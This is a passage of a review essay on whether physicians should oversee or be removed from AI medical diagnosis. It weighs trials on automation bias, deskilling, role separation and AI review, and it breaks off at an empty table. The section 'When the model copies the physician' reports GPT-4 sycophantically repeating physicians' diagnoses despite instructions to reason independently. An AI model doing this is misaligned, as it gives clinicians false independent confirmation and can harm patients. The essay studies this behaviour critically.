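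Even if AI caused the drop, physicians who had grown used to prompts may have just searched less carefully on days without them. That would be a habit rather than the lost skill that "deskilling" implies, and it could disappear faster. Three months is too short to tell whether the change lasts.

The loss should also be weighed against what the AI adds. A similar system raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in one randomised trial that Sánchez cites, and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent in another. Patients would benefit overall if the system were always on and always worked. The loss matters when the AI is unavailable or misses something, because the hospital then needs the physician as a safeguard.

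### Deskilling in diagnostic reasoning is still a prediction

Finding a growth on a screen is a different skill from working out why a patient is short of breath. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the colonoscopy study. He selected the studies alone, so he may have missed something. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a larger review, also found that researchers had rarely raised the problem and had not systematically followed clinicians over time to measure it.

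Warnings that AI will weaken trainees' reasoning are more common than measurements of whether it does. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* collects predictions that trainees will reason less for themselves when a fluent answer is always at hand, but many come from opinion pieces or surveys. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* discusses a study that followed trainees over time, but the study relied on self-reports of critical thinking, which may miss a decline that trainees don't notice.

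The prediction is still plausible. AHRQ points to the *generation effect*, in which people remember information better when they produce it than when they read it. A physician who reads the model's list of diagnoses every day practises less than one who writes her own. Trainees may be at greater risk than experienced physicians, because they could depend on the model before they have learned to diagnose without it. Neither Qazi's trial nor the other experiments with wrong advice can test the prediction, since they measured physicians on one occasion with the advice in front of them.

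### Remove the reviewer, or rebuild the review

The *JAMA* essay, whose reasoning Medical Economics summarises, treats weak oversight as a reason to remove physicians from diagnosis once AI reliably outperforms them. It cites both deskilling among endoscopists and physicians' tendency to reject good advice. On this view, sign-off by a physician who rarely notices errors reassures patients without protecting them and takes time she could spend on something else.

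Qazi's result supports only part of that case, because a physician who accepts a model's wrong answer leaves the patient no worse off than the model alone would. A hospital could reasonably keep a physician who misses many of the model's errors if she rarely changes its right answers to wrong ones, especially if the errors she catches are dangerous.

Adler-Milstein, Toro-Tobon and others draw the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. They want hospitals to stop relying on vigilance alone and to design the review around what people can do. The legal scholar Price accepts both conclusions, one for now and the other in the long run. For now, he would give clinicians narrow, clearly defined roles, with training and support, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). In the long run, he would have regulators evaluate AI systems as tools that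 can work without constant supervision.

Some evidence suggests that a better design helps. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a second trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), 72 trained physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

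In that trial, other models did much of the error detection. They may catch fewer of a model's own mistakes than planted ones, because language models tend to give the same wrong answers, as Zöller's study found. If so, the redesign would give a green light to some of the most dangerous errors.

A trial that could decide between removing physicians and redesigning their review would compare the model alone, ordinary review and redesigned review on the same stream of real cases, using the errors the model actually makes. It would have to run for months, so that reviewers had time to become complacent, and count the harm both from errors they missed and from correct answers they changed to wrong ones. To distinguish reviewers who catch 30 percent of errors from reviewers who catch 50 percent, at the usual thresholds for significance and power, each group needs about 93 errors. That takes about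 930 cases per group if the model is wrong 10 percent of the time, and 9,300 if it is wrong 1 percent of the time. The trial would favor removal if even redesigned review led to more harm than the model alone.

Deskilling needs a separate test. Hospitals could introduce a model in some departments before others, chosen at random, and have physicians in all of them diagnose new cases without it every few months. Some physicians in the departments with AI could also practise regularly on written cases, which would put no patient at risk. If their unaided diagnoses stayed accurate while those of colleagues who didn't practise got worse, hospitals could use such practice to preserve the skill. They would still need to find out whether the physicians who practised caught more of the model's mistakes.

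## Moving the physician from reasoning to review

With a warning light or a better prompt, the physician and the model still work on the same diagnosis. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who suggested letting AI read normal chest X-rays alone, think this is the problem. In their February 2025 newspaper essay, quoted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), they wrote that giving physicians AI tools and expecting automatic improvement doesn't work. *Beyond Assistance*, their July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, proposes *role separation*, in which the physician and the AI do different steps of the work, or see different patients, instead of both judging the same case.

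According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, Rajpurkar and Topol blame shared work for both automation bias and automation neglect. A radiologist who never sees the AI's opinion of a scan can neither trust it too much nor ignore it. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a news article from the radiologists' society that publishes the journal, describes three versions of the proposal:

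- *AI first*: the AI does the opening part of the work, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- *Doctor first*: the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the AI drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- *Case allocation*: the AI handles some cases alone, the radiologist handles others alone, and they share the rest.

A hospital could switch between these versions. A trauma centre might have the AI go first on chest X-rays overnight, and have radiologists go first when teaching residents. Rajpurkar and Topol don't claim to have shown that any version works. They ask hospitals to run pilot programmes and publish the results. Rajpurkar also says that no AI can yet do the full range of a senior resident's tasks.

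If the AI only summarises records or drafts reports, the radiologist still makes the diagnosis. This does little to address the concern of someone who believes the model diagnoses better. The question of removing physicians from diagnosis arises only when the model diagnoses and the physician does something else.

### The physician gathers the facts and the model diagnoses

*Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DxDirector-7B, a language model that directs the diagnosis and uses physicians as its assistants. The model starts with only the patient's vague complaint and, at each step, generates the next question to settle. If medical knowledge is enough, the model answers the question itself. If someone has to examine the patient or run a test, the model prompts a physician to do so and enter the result. For a man with chest pain, the model would request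 an electrocardiogram, the physician would record one, and the model would choose the next step.

During training, the researchers rewarded correct answers first. Among equally correct approaches, they gave a higher reward to those that required less of physicians. The final output lists which steps the model did and which the physician did, so that a hospital can trace a misdiagnosis to one or the other.

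DxDirector-7B was more accurate than much larger models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on four public collections totaling about 26,000 cases. In those tests, GPT-4o played the physician instead of a human and looked up each requested finding in the case file, so the results don't account for findings a physician might miss, such as a swollen liver. Xu and colleagues also tested the model on 160 real cases from a Chinese hospital, with specialists helping to judge the results. In many departments, the model's diagnoses could replace a specialist's in 60 to 75 percent of cases.

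Under this arrangement, the physician supplies only the facts the model requests. Suppose the man with chest pain winces when he takes off his coat, which suggests a strained muscle. This is useful information, but if the system is trained to ask as little as possible, its questions may never cover it. Hospitals could let physicians volunteer such observations, but recognising that a wince matters takes some of the diagnostic skill that the arrangement is meant to make unnecessary.

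### Dividing cases by the model's confidence

Rajpurkar told Radiology Today in May 2025 that case allocation was the most promising approach. A hospital could divide cases by difficulty, or let the model handle those where its confidence is high and send the rest to a physician.

Simple algebra shows when this helps. Let the model keep a share *c* of the cases. On the cases it passes on, let *a* be the accuracy it would have had and *p* the physicians' accuracy. Compared with the model alone, dividing the cases changes overall accuracy by

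(1 − *c*) × (*p* − *a*).

Dividing cases between the model and physicians therefore beats using the model alone only if physicians are more accurate than the model on the cases it passes to them, whatever their average accuracy on all cases. Suppose a model working alone would get 90 of 100 cases right. It keeps 80 cases and gets 76 of them right, and it would have gotten 14 of the other 20 right. The total rises to 92 if physicians get 16 of those 20 right, and falls to 88 if they get 12 right.

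Giving routine cases to AI and complex ones to physicians could lower accuracy, because the models' lead over physicians has tended to be larger on hard cases. In the dermatology study, CORA outscored unaided physicians even on the questions where its answer lacked a supporting citation, so handing those questions to physicians would have lowered the score. In a clinic, physicians might do better than the AI on doubtful cases because they can order another test or call a specialist.

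Confidence also has to be *calibrated*, so that diagnoses given 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. Even a well-calibrated model makes some confident mistakes. In the invented example, case allocation lets the model diagnose 80 cases autonomously, and four of its ten errors are among them. No physician sees those four errors before they take effect.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. When the AI found no clot, radiologists agreed 97 percent of the time, so letting the AI clear those scans alone would have changed the diagnosis for about 3 in 100 of those patients.

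Some of those patients might have been better off. After a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't, a radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54 percent of follow-up scans done within 30 days. That doesn't prove the first diagnosis wrong, because a clot can dissolve with treatment, and patients who get a second scan may not be typical. But if about half of the disputed clots were real, the AI would have missed a clot in 1 to 2 of every 100 patients it cleared. An untreated clot in the lung can kill, so a hospital might reasonably keep a radiologist on these scans and still let AI clear others.

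### Guardrailed AMIE: the physician as reviewer

In case allocation, physicians don't check the model's answers on the cases assigned to it. Google's researchers tested the opposite arrangement, in which a physician reviews every case but doesn't conduct the interview. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted AMIE into guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), which questions the patient but withholds individual medical advice, defined as a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient. The physician can approve the advice hours after the interview.

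g-AMIE interviews the patient in three phases. It collects the history until it can list possible diagnoses, asks questions that help to choose between them, and then summarises the patient's answers so that the patient can correct the summary. A second program checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and replied that it couldn't provide a diagnosis.

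Another program then writes a note with the patient's account, the measurable findings, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The reviewing physician sees both beside the full transcript. She can edit any part of either, then approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tried this in 60 invented scenarios, with actors playing the patients over text chat. Each actor played the same scenario three times: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, but they have less training than physicians and often work under supervision. Like g-AMIE, both human groups had to withhold advice and write a note and message. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the results without being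 told whether a person or a program had conducted the interview, and 19 others rated the work.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-ranked diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

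A language model scored the diagnoses in the second row, and physicians gave the overall ratings in the last row. The actors also preferred g-AMIE, including for how it showed empathy and listened.

The comparison with clinicians is weak evidence of their ability because the researchers designed the task around what an AI can do. Physicians normally discuss a diagnosis as they go, and those in the study had no training in withholding it or in consulting by text. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge clinicians. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

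Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 percent less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study, and typing is slow, so the saving over an ordinary spoken appointment could be smaller or disappear. Reviewers also spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians', probably because its notes were longer. In interviews, reviewers said that reading and editing the notes took considerable effort.

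### Edits that made the diagnoses worse

Because the raters saw each draft before and after editing, the study shows what review added to the model's work. The physician's edits improved the quality of the diagnoses in four of g-AMIE's 60 scenarios (6.7 percent), lowered it in 13 (21.7 percent) and made no difference in 43 (71.7 percent).

The same reviewers did better with human drafts, improving the diagnoses in 12 of the early-career physicians' scenarios and in 10 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. This fits the general pattern in the meta-analyses, where people add more to a weak partner than to a strong one.

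This result calls for caution. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split as uneven as 4 to 13 would still happen about one time in 20. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that regression towards the mean could explain part of the result. g-AMIE's drafts started with higher ratings, and a draft rated highly partly by luck will tend to get a lower rating the second time, even if the edits did no harm.

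Dislike of AI is an unlikely explanation because the reviewers weren't told which drafts came from a program, though the length of g-AMIE's notes may have given it away. Lack of preparation is more plausible, since nobody had trained them for this job. They could also question the patient themselves only by sending the case for a follow-up consultation. Independent raters thought reviewers had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3 percent of g-AMIE's scenarios.

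The diagnosis ratings also don't measure some of what the reviewers contributed. Reviewers often added urgent tests or told the patient to seek a higher level of care, which might prevent a death without improving the list of diagnoses. They also consistently corrected false statements in the notes, according to the researchers' reading of the edits. g-AMIE's notes contained such errors about as often as the clinicians' did. One note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely because of its absence.

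A reviewer can find that error by reading the transcript, where the patient mentions the pain. But when she judges whether an inflamed gallbladder is more likely than an ulcer, she is giving a second opinion on the same evidence, and the AI is the better diagnostician. Reviewers might therefore do more good by checking the facts in the note and leaving the ranking of diagnoses alone unless a corrected fact changes it. The study didn't test this narrower role.

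Even fact-checking requires someone to read the transcript. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found that when AMIE interviewed real patients in a clinic, physicians read the transcript before the appointment only 73 percent of the time.

Reviewers also change with practice, so a short experiment can't show how a permanent arrangement would work. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham followed at first rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI reported, but only 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, so patients at the same hospital were getting very different kinds of review.

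### Two workflows that narrowed the gap

The early-career physicians and reviewers in Google's study divided the work. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instead kept physicians reasoning about the whole case and changed how they worked with the model. The team, which included several researchers from Goh's trial, wanted to know whether better design would help physicians who use GPT-4. They reused that trial's six vignettes and scoring form with 70 new physicians.

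Each physician pasted the whole case into a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The model and the physician each analysed the case, and the model could then compare their diagnoses, mark where they agreed and criticise each one. The researchers assigned 27 physicians to see the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources, and could revise their answers after seeing the model's.

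| | Goh's trial | Everett's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without the model | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with the model | 76% | 85% (model first), 82% (physician first) |
| Model alone | 92% | 87% (mean), 89.5% (median) |

Goh's figures are medians, and Everett's are means unless marked otherwise. Everett and colleagues give the model's score as 90 percent in their summary, which appears to be the rounded median.

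Both workflows outscored conventional resources, by 9.9 points when the model's analysis came first (95 percent confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and by 6.8 points when the physician's came first (4.0 to 9.6). Total scores did not differ significantly between the two workflows, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

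It isn't clear which change helped. In Goh's trial, physicians typed whatever questions they liked, while Everett's facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the full case. Everett's physicians were also more used to chatbots: 8 percent were first-time users, compared with 32 percent in Goh's trial. No group simply pasted the case into an ordinary chatbot, so we can't rule out that the side-by-side comparison added little.

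### "Not distinguishable" does not mean "equal"

Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the assisted physicians and the model alone. The data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one, so the result does not show that the two perform equally well.

The trial had little power to detect such a difference. The researchers planned its size to detect a 10-point gap between the two workflows, and the comparison with the model was secondary. They scored the model on only 30 answers, five for each vignette. The model scored 87 percent, and physicians who answered first scored 82 percent. If the reported p-value of 0.20 applies to this gap, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 13 points, so physicians could be slightly better than the model or much worse.

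To show that two scores are equal for practical purposes, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, say three points, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. A small trial has too little data to do this, and can detect only very large differences.

The model's score may also be too low. The model was told to list seven next steps without ranking them, but the form had room for only three, so the graders counted the first three and gave no credit for better suggestions later in the list.

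### When the model copies the physician

The order of answers affected the model as well as the physicians. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the model listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3 percent of cases when it had not seen the physician's answer, and in 48 percent when it answered second. The share of cases in which it listed all the physician's next steps rose from 24 to 52 percent.

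*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 preprint by Everett and colleagues, reports that the model did this even though its prompt required it to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's. The researchers attribute the copying to *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them.

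A physician who lists reflux and sees it on the model's list may take that as independent confirmation, when the model has only repeated her idea. A hospital could prevent this by running the model before anyone enters a diagnosis and hiding the result until the physician has entered hers.

Letting physicians answer first also leaves many of their mistakes in place. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made their own diagnoses before seeing an AI agent's suggestions. Each then corrected between 35 and 47 percent of their wrong diagnoses. Showing physicians the model's answer first may increase that share, but their judgment would no longer be independent.

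### The argument from closing the gap

Defenders of physicians can answer the argument for removal with Everett's trial. In Goh's trial, assisted physicians scored 16 points below GPT-4. In Everett's, which used the same cases, a similar model and a better workflow, the difference was between 2 and 5 points and might be zero. If new instructions and a paste command can recover most of the loss, Goh's result was evidence against a bad way of using the model and did not show that a physician's involvement must make the diagnosis worse.

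This is a good reply to anyone who thinks involving physicians must always produce the gap seen in Goh's trial, but it is a much weaker reason to keep them. The gap can close because physicians correct more of the AI's mistakes or merely because they reject fewer of its correct answers, and a physician who copies every answer closes it completely.

Everett and colleagues' counts don't show which happened. After seeing the model's analysis, physicians who had answered first improved their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. These changes are relative to the physicians' own first answers, so they show that the model helped the physicians. To show that the physicians helped the model, someone would have to count the model errors they corrected. One physician did catch the model calling a patient feverish at 99.6 °F, which is below the usual threshold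 of 100.4. Like the abdominal pain missing from g-AMIE's note, this error concerned a checkable fact.

A supporter of removal can therefore accept the whole argument and still object to the time physicians spend. Physicians in the two workflows spent on average about ten and a half and eleven and a half minutes on each case. For 100 patients, that is between 17 and 19 hours of work for a score that at best matches the model's. If the diagnosis is no better, physicians could spend those hours seeing patients who are still waiting. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* goes further, arguing that a human in or on the loop is likely to make the AI's performance worse. The edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses fit that prediction, while Everett's results are too imprecise to support or contradict it.

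Removing the physician from diagnosis would often free less time than the objection about physician time assumes. If a physician has to examine the patient, explain the result and agree on treatment anyway, she already knows the case, and looking over the model's diagnosis might take her a minute or two. Catching an occasional dangerous error could be worth that time, provided she rarely changes right answers. If she would otherwise have no contact with the patient, as in g-AMIE's design, the review alone has to justify all the time she spends on the case.

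Physicians would find it harder to keep up with a better model. o1-preview scored a median of 97 percent on these same six vignettes, so physicians using it would have to accept nearly all of its answers to match that score. The fifth premise of the argument for removal, that moving physicians to review doesn't solve the problem, has some support when reviewers reconsider the diagnosis itself. The premise remains untested for reviewers who check only whether the facts behind the diagnosis are true.

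## Studies with patients instead of written cases

Most of the comparisons so far used facts that a clinician had already organized or that an actor or program supplied on request. Real patients forget to mention a medicine, change their story between conversations, or book an appointment about one complaint when they want to discuss another. The sixth premise of the argument for removal is that the model keeps its lead with such patients. A few studies have begun to test this in working clinics.

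### An AI that questions patients before a video visit

Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, runs a virtual clinic for urgent complaints. A patient describes the problem in an app, and an AI asks about 25 questions over five minutes. It uses the answers and the patient's medical record to rank possible diagnoses and suggest prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video. The AI, made by K Health, uses rules from clinical guidelines and several programs trained on the records of past telehealth patients, rather than a language model.

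In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) compared the advice the AI gave before the video call with the physician's final decision in 461 visits during June and July 2024. Experienced physicians rated both on a four-level scale from optimal to potentially harmful. They rated the AI's advice optimal in 77.1 percent of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1 percent. They considered 2.8 percent of the AI's recommendations and 4.6 percent of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful. The AI scored higher in 20.8 percent of visits, the physician in 11.3 percent, and the rest were ties.

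No clinician had prepared these cases. The AI used patients' own answers and their records, while the physicians had the same material and could also talk to the patient. This appears to be good evidence that an AI can still outperform physicians outside written cases.

However, urinary complaints account for roughly two thirds of the AI's net advantage, although only about a fifth of patients had them. The AI scored higher in 40.8 percent of these patients' visits and the physician in 9.2 percent. Among patients with respiratory symptoms, about two thirds of the total, the figures were 15.9 and 11.7 percent. A typical fault was treating a patient with repeated urinary infections without ordering a urine culture. A physician who does this may have the right diagnosis and still lose points, so the ratings measure adherence to guidelines as well as diagnostic accuracy.

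Physicians did better when a patient's story changed between the chat and the call. They were also better at avoiding needless trips to the emergency department, and they corrected some diagnoses by looking at the patient, for example when they saw thrush in the mouth.

### Whether the physicians read the advice

Nobody knows how many of these physicians saw the AI's recommendations, because the clinic's software showed them only to physicians who scrolled down. Caroline Goldzweig, a senior author of the study, called this its "major uncertainty", according to ConsultantLive's *Cedars Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care*.

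How to interpret the result depends on how many physicians scrolled down to the AI's advice. If most never did, the study compares an AI with physicians who didn't use its advice and contains no information about overrides. If most read the advice, they overrode it in many of the 199 visits where their decisions differed from it, and on balance those overrides lowered the ratings. Citing the study as proof of either interpretation would be a mistake.

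### Which visits the comparison left out

The researchers started with 1,023 visits and removed more than half. They dropped 290 because the complaint fell outside the five groups (respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental) in which earlier work had found the AI accurate. They dropped another 94 because the records were incomplete and 45 because the clinician was not a physician.

The remaining 133 exclusions matter most. In these visits the AI had withheld its usual advice, which it does when the patient's chance of needing an emergency department is neither clearly high nor clearly low. A wrong decision about such a patient could be very dangerous. In the 461 visits the study included, the AI scored higher than the physician in about 96 and lower in about 52, a lead of 44 visits. If the AI had been required to advise in the 133 excluded visits, and physicians had scored higher in about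 44 more of them than the AI did, its lead would have disappeared.

The study therefore supports dividing cases between AI and physicians more than it supports removing physicians from the clinic. An AI that can identify which patients to refer may do very well with the others, but someone still has to diagnose the patients it refers.

The ratings also depended heavily on judgement. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI because the formats differed. In 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the physician disagreed, the first two raters' scores differed so much that the researchers brought in a third rater. K Health, which has a joint venture with Cedars-Sinai, paid for the study, and its employees helped to extract the data, analyse it and conduct the ratings. Zeltzer and colleagues state that the sponsor did not influence their interpretation, but a ten-point difference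 is weaker evidence when the raters are not blinded. The researchers also had no follow-up data, so they could not tell whether the patients with the better-rated advice recovered faster.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

K Health's AI chooses which questions to ask, whereas users of an ordinary chatbot usually decide what to tell it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the ordinary approach works with 1,298 adults in the UK.

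Each participant received a written scenario and had to act as though it were happening to them at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to use one of three language models or to join a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

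| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action, which participants overall did 43 percent of the time. The models alone were right only 56.3 percent of the time on that question, so their advantage over people was smaller there than in naming conditions.

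The table shows two separate losses. The first happened while participants were describing the problem. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

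The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. At best, participants listed that condition in about half of those conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0 percent of them were relevant, so participants had to choose. The conditions they listed were relevant only slightly more often, 38.7 percent of the time.

An autonomous system would avoid the second loss, because the model's diagnosis would take effect whether or not the patient recognised it as correct, but it would still face the first. The trial included no physicians, so it can't show that a physician would have obtained the missing facts. It does show that a model's score on complete descriptions poorly predicts its score when an untrained person describes the case.

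Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants. The tested models scored higher with these simulated users than with people, and the two sets of scores were only weakly related. Programs supplied the patient's side of the case in the Microsoft and MIRA studies, so the systems' scores there may be too high, and rankings based on such tests may not hold with real patients.

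### Whether the script explains the failure

Ezekiel Emanuel, who wrote the *JAMA* essay with Vinod Khosla, and Baker-Butler have objected that the trial's participants were relaying a scripted illness rather than their own. The objection has some force, because a person who has the headache knows how it began and can answer questions that the script doesn't cover. She also has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully than a participant whose health doesn't depend on the answer.

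But the control group worked from the same scripts. If acting out an illness were the whole problem, it should have hurt both groups equally, and the people with models would still have done at least as well as the people with a search engine. The scripts could explain why they did worse only if a script does more harm in a conversation than in a search. That could be true, since a chatbot may ask follow-up questions and a search engine doesn't, but the scripts included details of the person's life and medical history that would have answered some of them.

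The objection is stronger when applied to the gap between the models alone and the people using them. The control group doesn't help answer it there, because that group had no model. Some of the drop from about 95 percent to under 35 percent may well come from participants who skimmed the script or didn't care enough.

Scripts can also make the task easier, because participants had the relevant facts in writing and could have copied them into the chat. A real patient has to notice which sensations matter and put them into words, possibly while frightened or in pain. So it is unclear whether real patients would do better or worse than these participants. A fair test would have people describe their own new symptoms to a chatbot before seeing a clinician, and compare the result with the diagnosis that later tests confirm.

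Anyone who rejects the trial for using scripts should also discount studies in which actors play the patients, including several that favour AI.

### AMIE with actors and then with patients

Google's AMIE got its strongest results with actors playing patients. The introduction to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* summarises these earlier studies, which used staged consultations like those in medical school exams. AMIE's diagnostic reasoning matched that of primary care physicians and was better in some respects. The physicians had to consult by text, which is not how they normally work.

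AMIE differs from the chatbots in the Oxford trial in ways that could prevent the first of the two losses. It chooses each question from a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information, so if a patient doesn't mention that a headache began suddenly, AMIE will probably ask. Like g-AMIE, the version that withholds advice, it also lets the patient correct its summary. The poor results of ordinary chatbots may therefore be due more to how those products hold a conversation than to the limits of language models.

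The feasibility study then tried AMIE on real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. A physician watched each conversation live through screen sharing and could stop it. AMIE told the patient which diagnoses might be worth discussing, and the clinic's physician or nurse practitioner received the transcript before the visit.

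Ninety-eight of the patients went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's records and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included that diagnosis or something very close to it in 88 of the 98 cases (90 percent). The diagnosis was among its first three in 75 percent of cases and in first place in 56 percent. g-AMIE ranked the right diagnosis first in 81.7 percent of its acted scenarios. The two studies used different systems, cases and standards, so the difference doesn't measure how much accuracy drops with real patients, but it is a reason not to assume that results with actors will hold in a clinic.

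The reference diagnosis was also less certain than in a vignette. A test had confirmed it in only 46 patients. For many of the others, whose complaint may have cleared up by itself, it was what the clinician had concluded at the visit, usually after reading AMIE's list. Clinicians who had read the material said in 57 percent of their surveys that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. If a clinician adopted AMIE's suggestion and nobody tested it, AMIE would be scored as correct even if the suggestion was wrong. Accuracy was somewhat lower among the patients with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant.

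### No lead over the clinicians

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective. With 98 patients, a modest difference in diagnostic quality in either direction could have gone undetected.

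The clinicians could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's own work, while AMIE had only the chat. The researchers also shortened AMIE's lists to match the clinicians', so that length wouldn't reveal which were AMIE's. The comparison is unfair to AMIE as a test of reasoning, but it is more relevant to whether physicians should be removed from diagnosis, because a patient diagnosed by AMIE alone would also go unexamined unless someone else did the examination and gave AMIE the findings.

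The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety. They stepped in three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. With no stops in a hundred conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, which would be far too high for a service that saw thousands of patients a week.

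The patients were also a select group. About 10 percent of those with urgent visits during the study agreed to take part, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's usual patients. The study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, needed emergency care or had no computer. Two people proved ineligible only after they began chatting, because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason recorded for their appointment. Alphabet funded this study too.

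In an exploratory analysis, AMIE's confidence rose as each conversation went on but was not associated with accuracy. When its early diagnoses were wrong, further questions did not help much. If that holds for other models, a hospital could not rely on a model's own confidence to decide which cases to leave to it and which need a physician. K Health's system partly avoids this problem because it withholds advice based on the estimated chance of an emergency referral rather than its certainty about the diagnosis.

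### An AI that checks the clinician in Kenya

None of these studies followed patients to find out whether better advice improved their health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did follow patients, at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the work, calls it one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes.

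The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private network. Most of the care there comes from clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients by themselves. The AI, called AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while the officer types notes into the medical record. It shows a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer can read the AI's explanation and is free to ignore it. The AI does not talk to patients or make the diagnosis. It checks the officer's work, which reverses the arrangement in which a physician reviews an AI's draft.

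Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who, while examining an infant, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, a possible sign of a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her and says she would otherwise have missed the defect and sent the child home. Her account can't establish what would have happened without the tool, but it does show that someone had to hear the sound before any program could use it.

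The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Each patient belonged to the same group as their officer. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis covered 9,347 of them. Research assistants who did not know which group patients were in telephoned them after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two physicians from an independent panel judged each possible failure without knowing which group the officer was in.

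In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the result was more common with AI Consult, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common.

| Result | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
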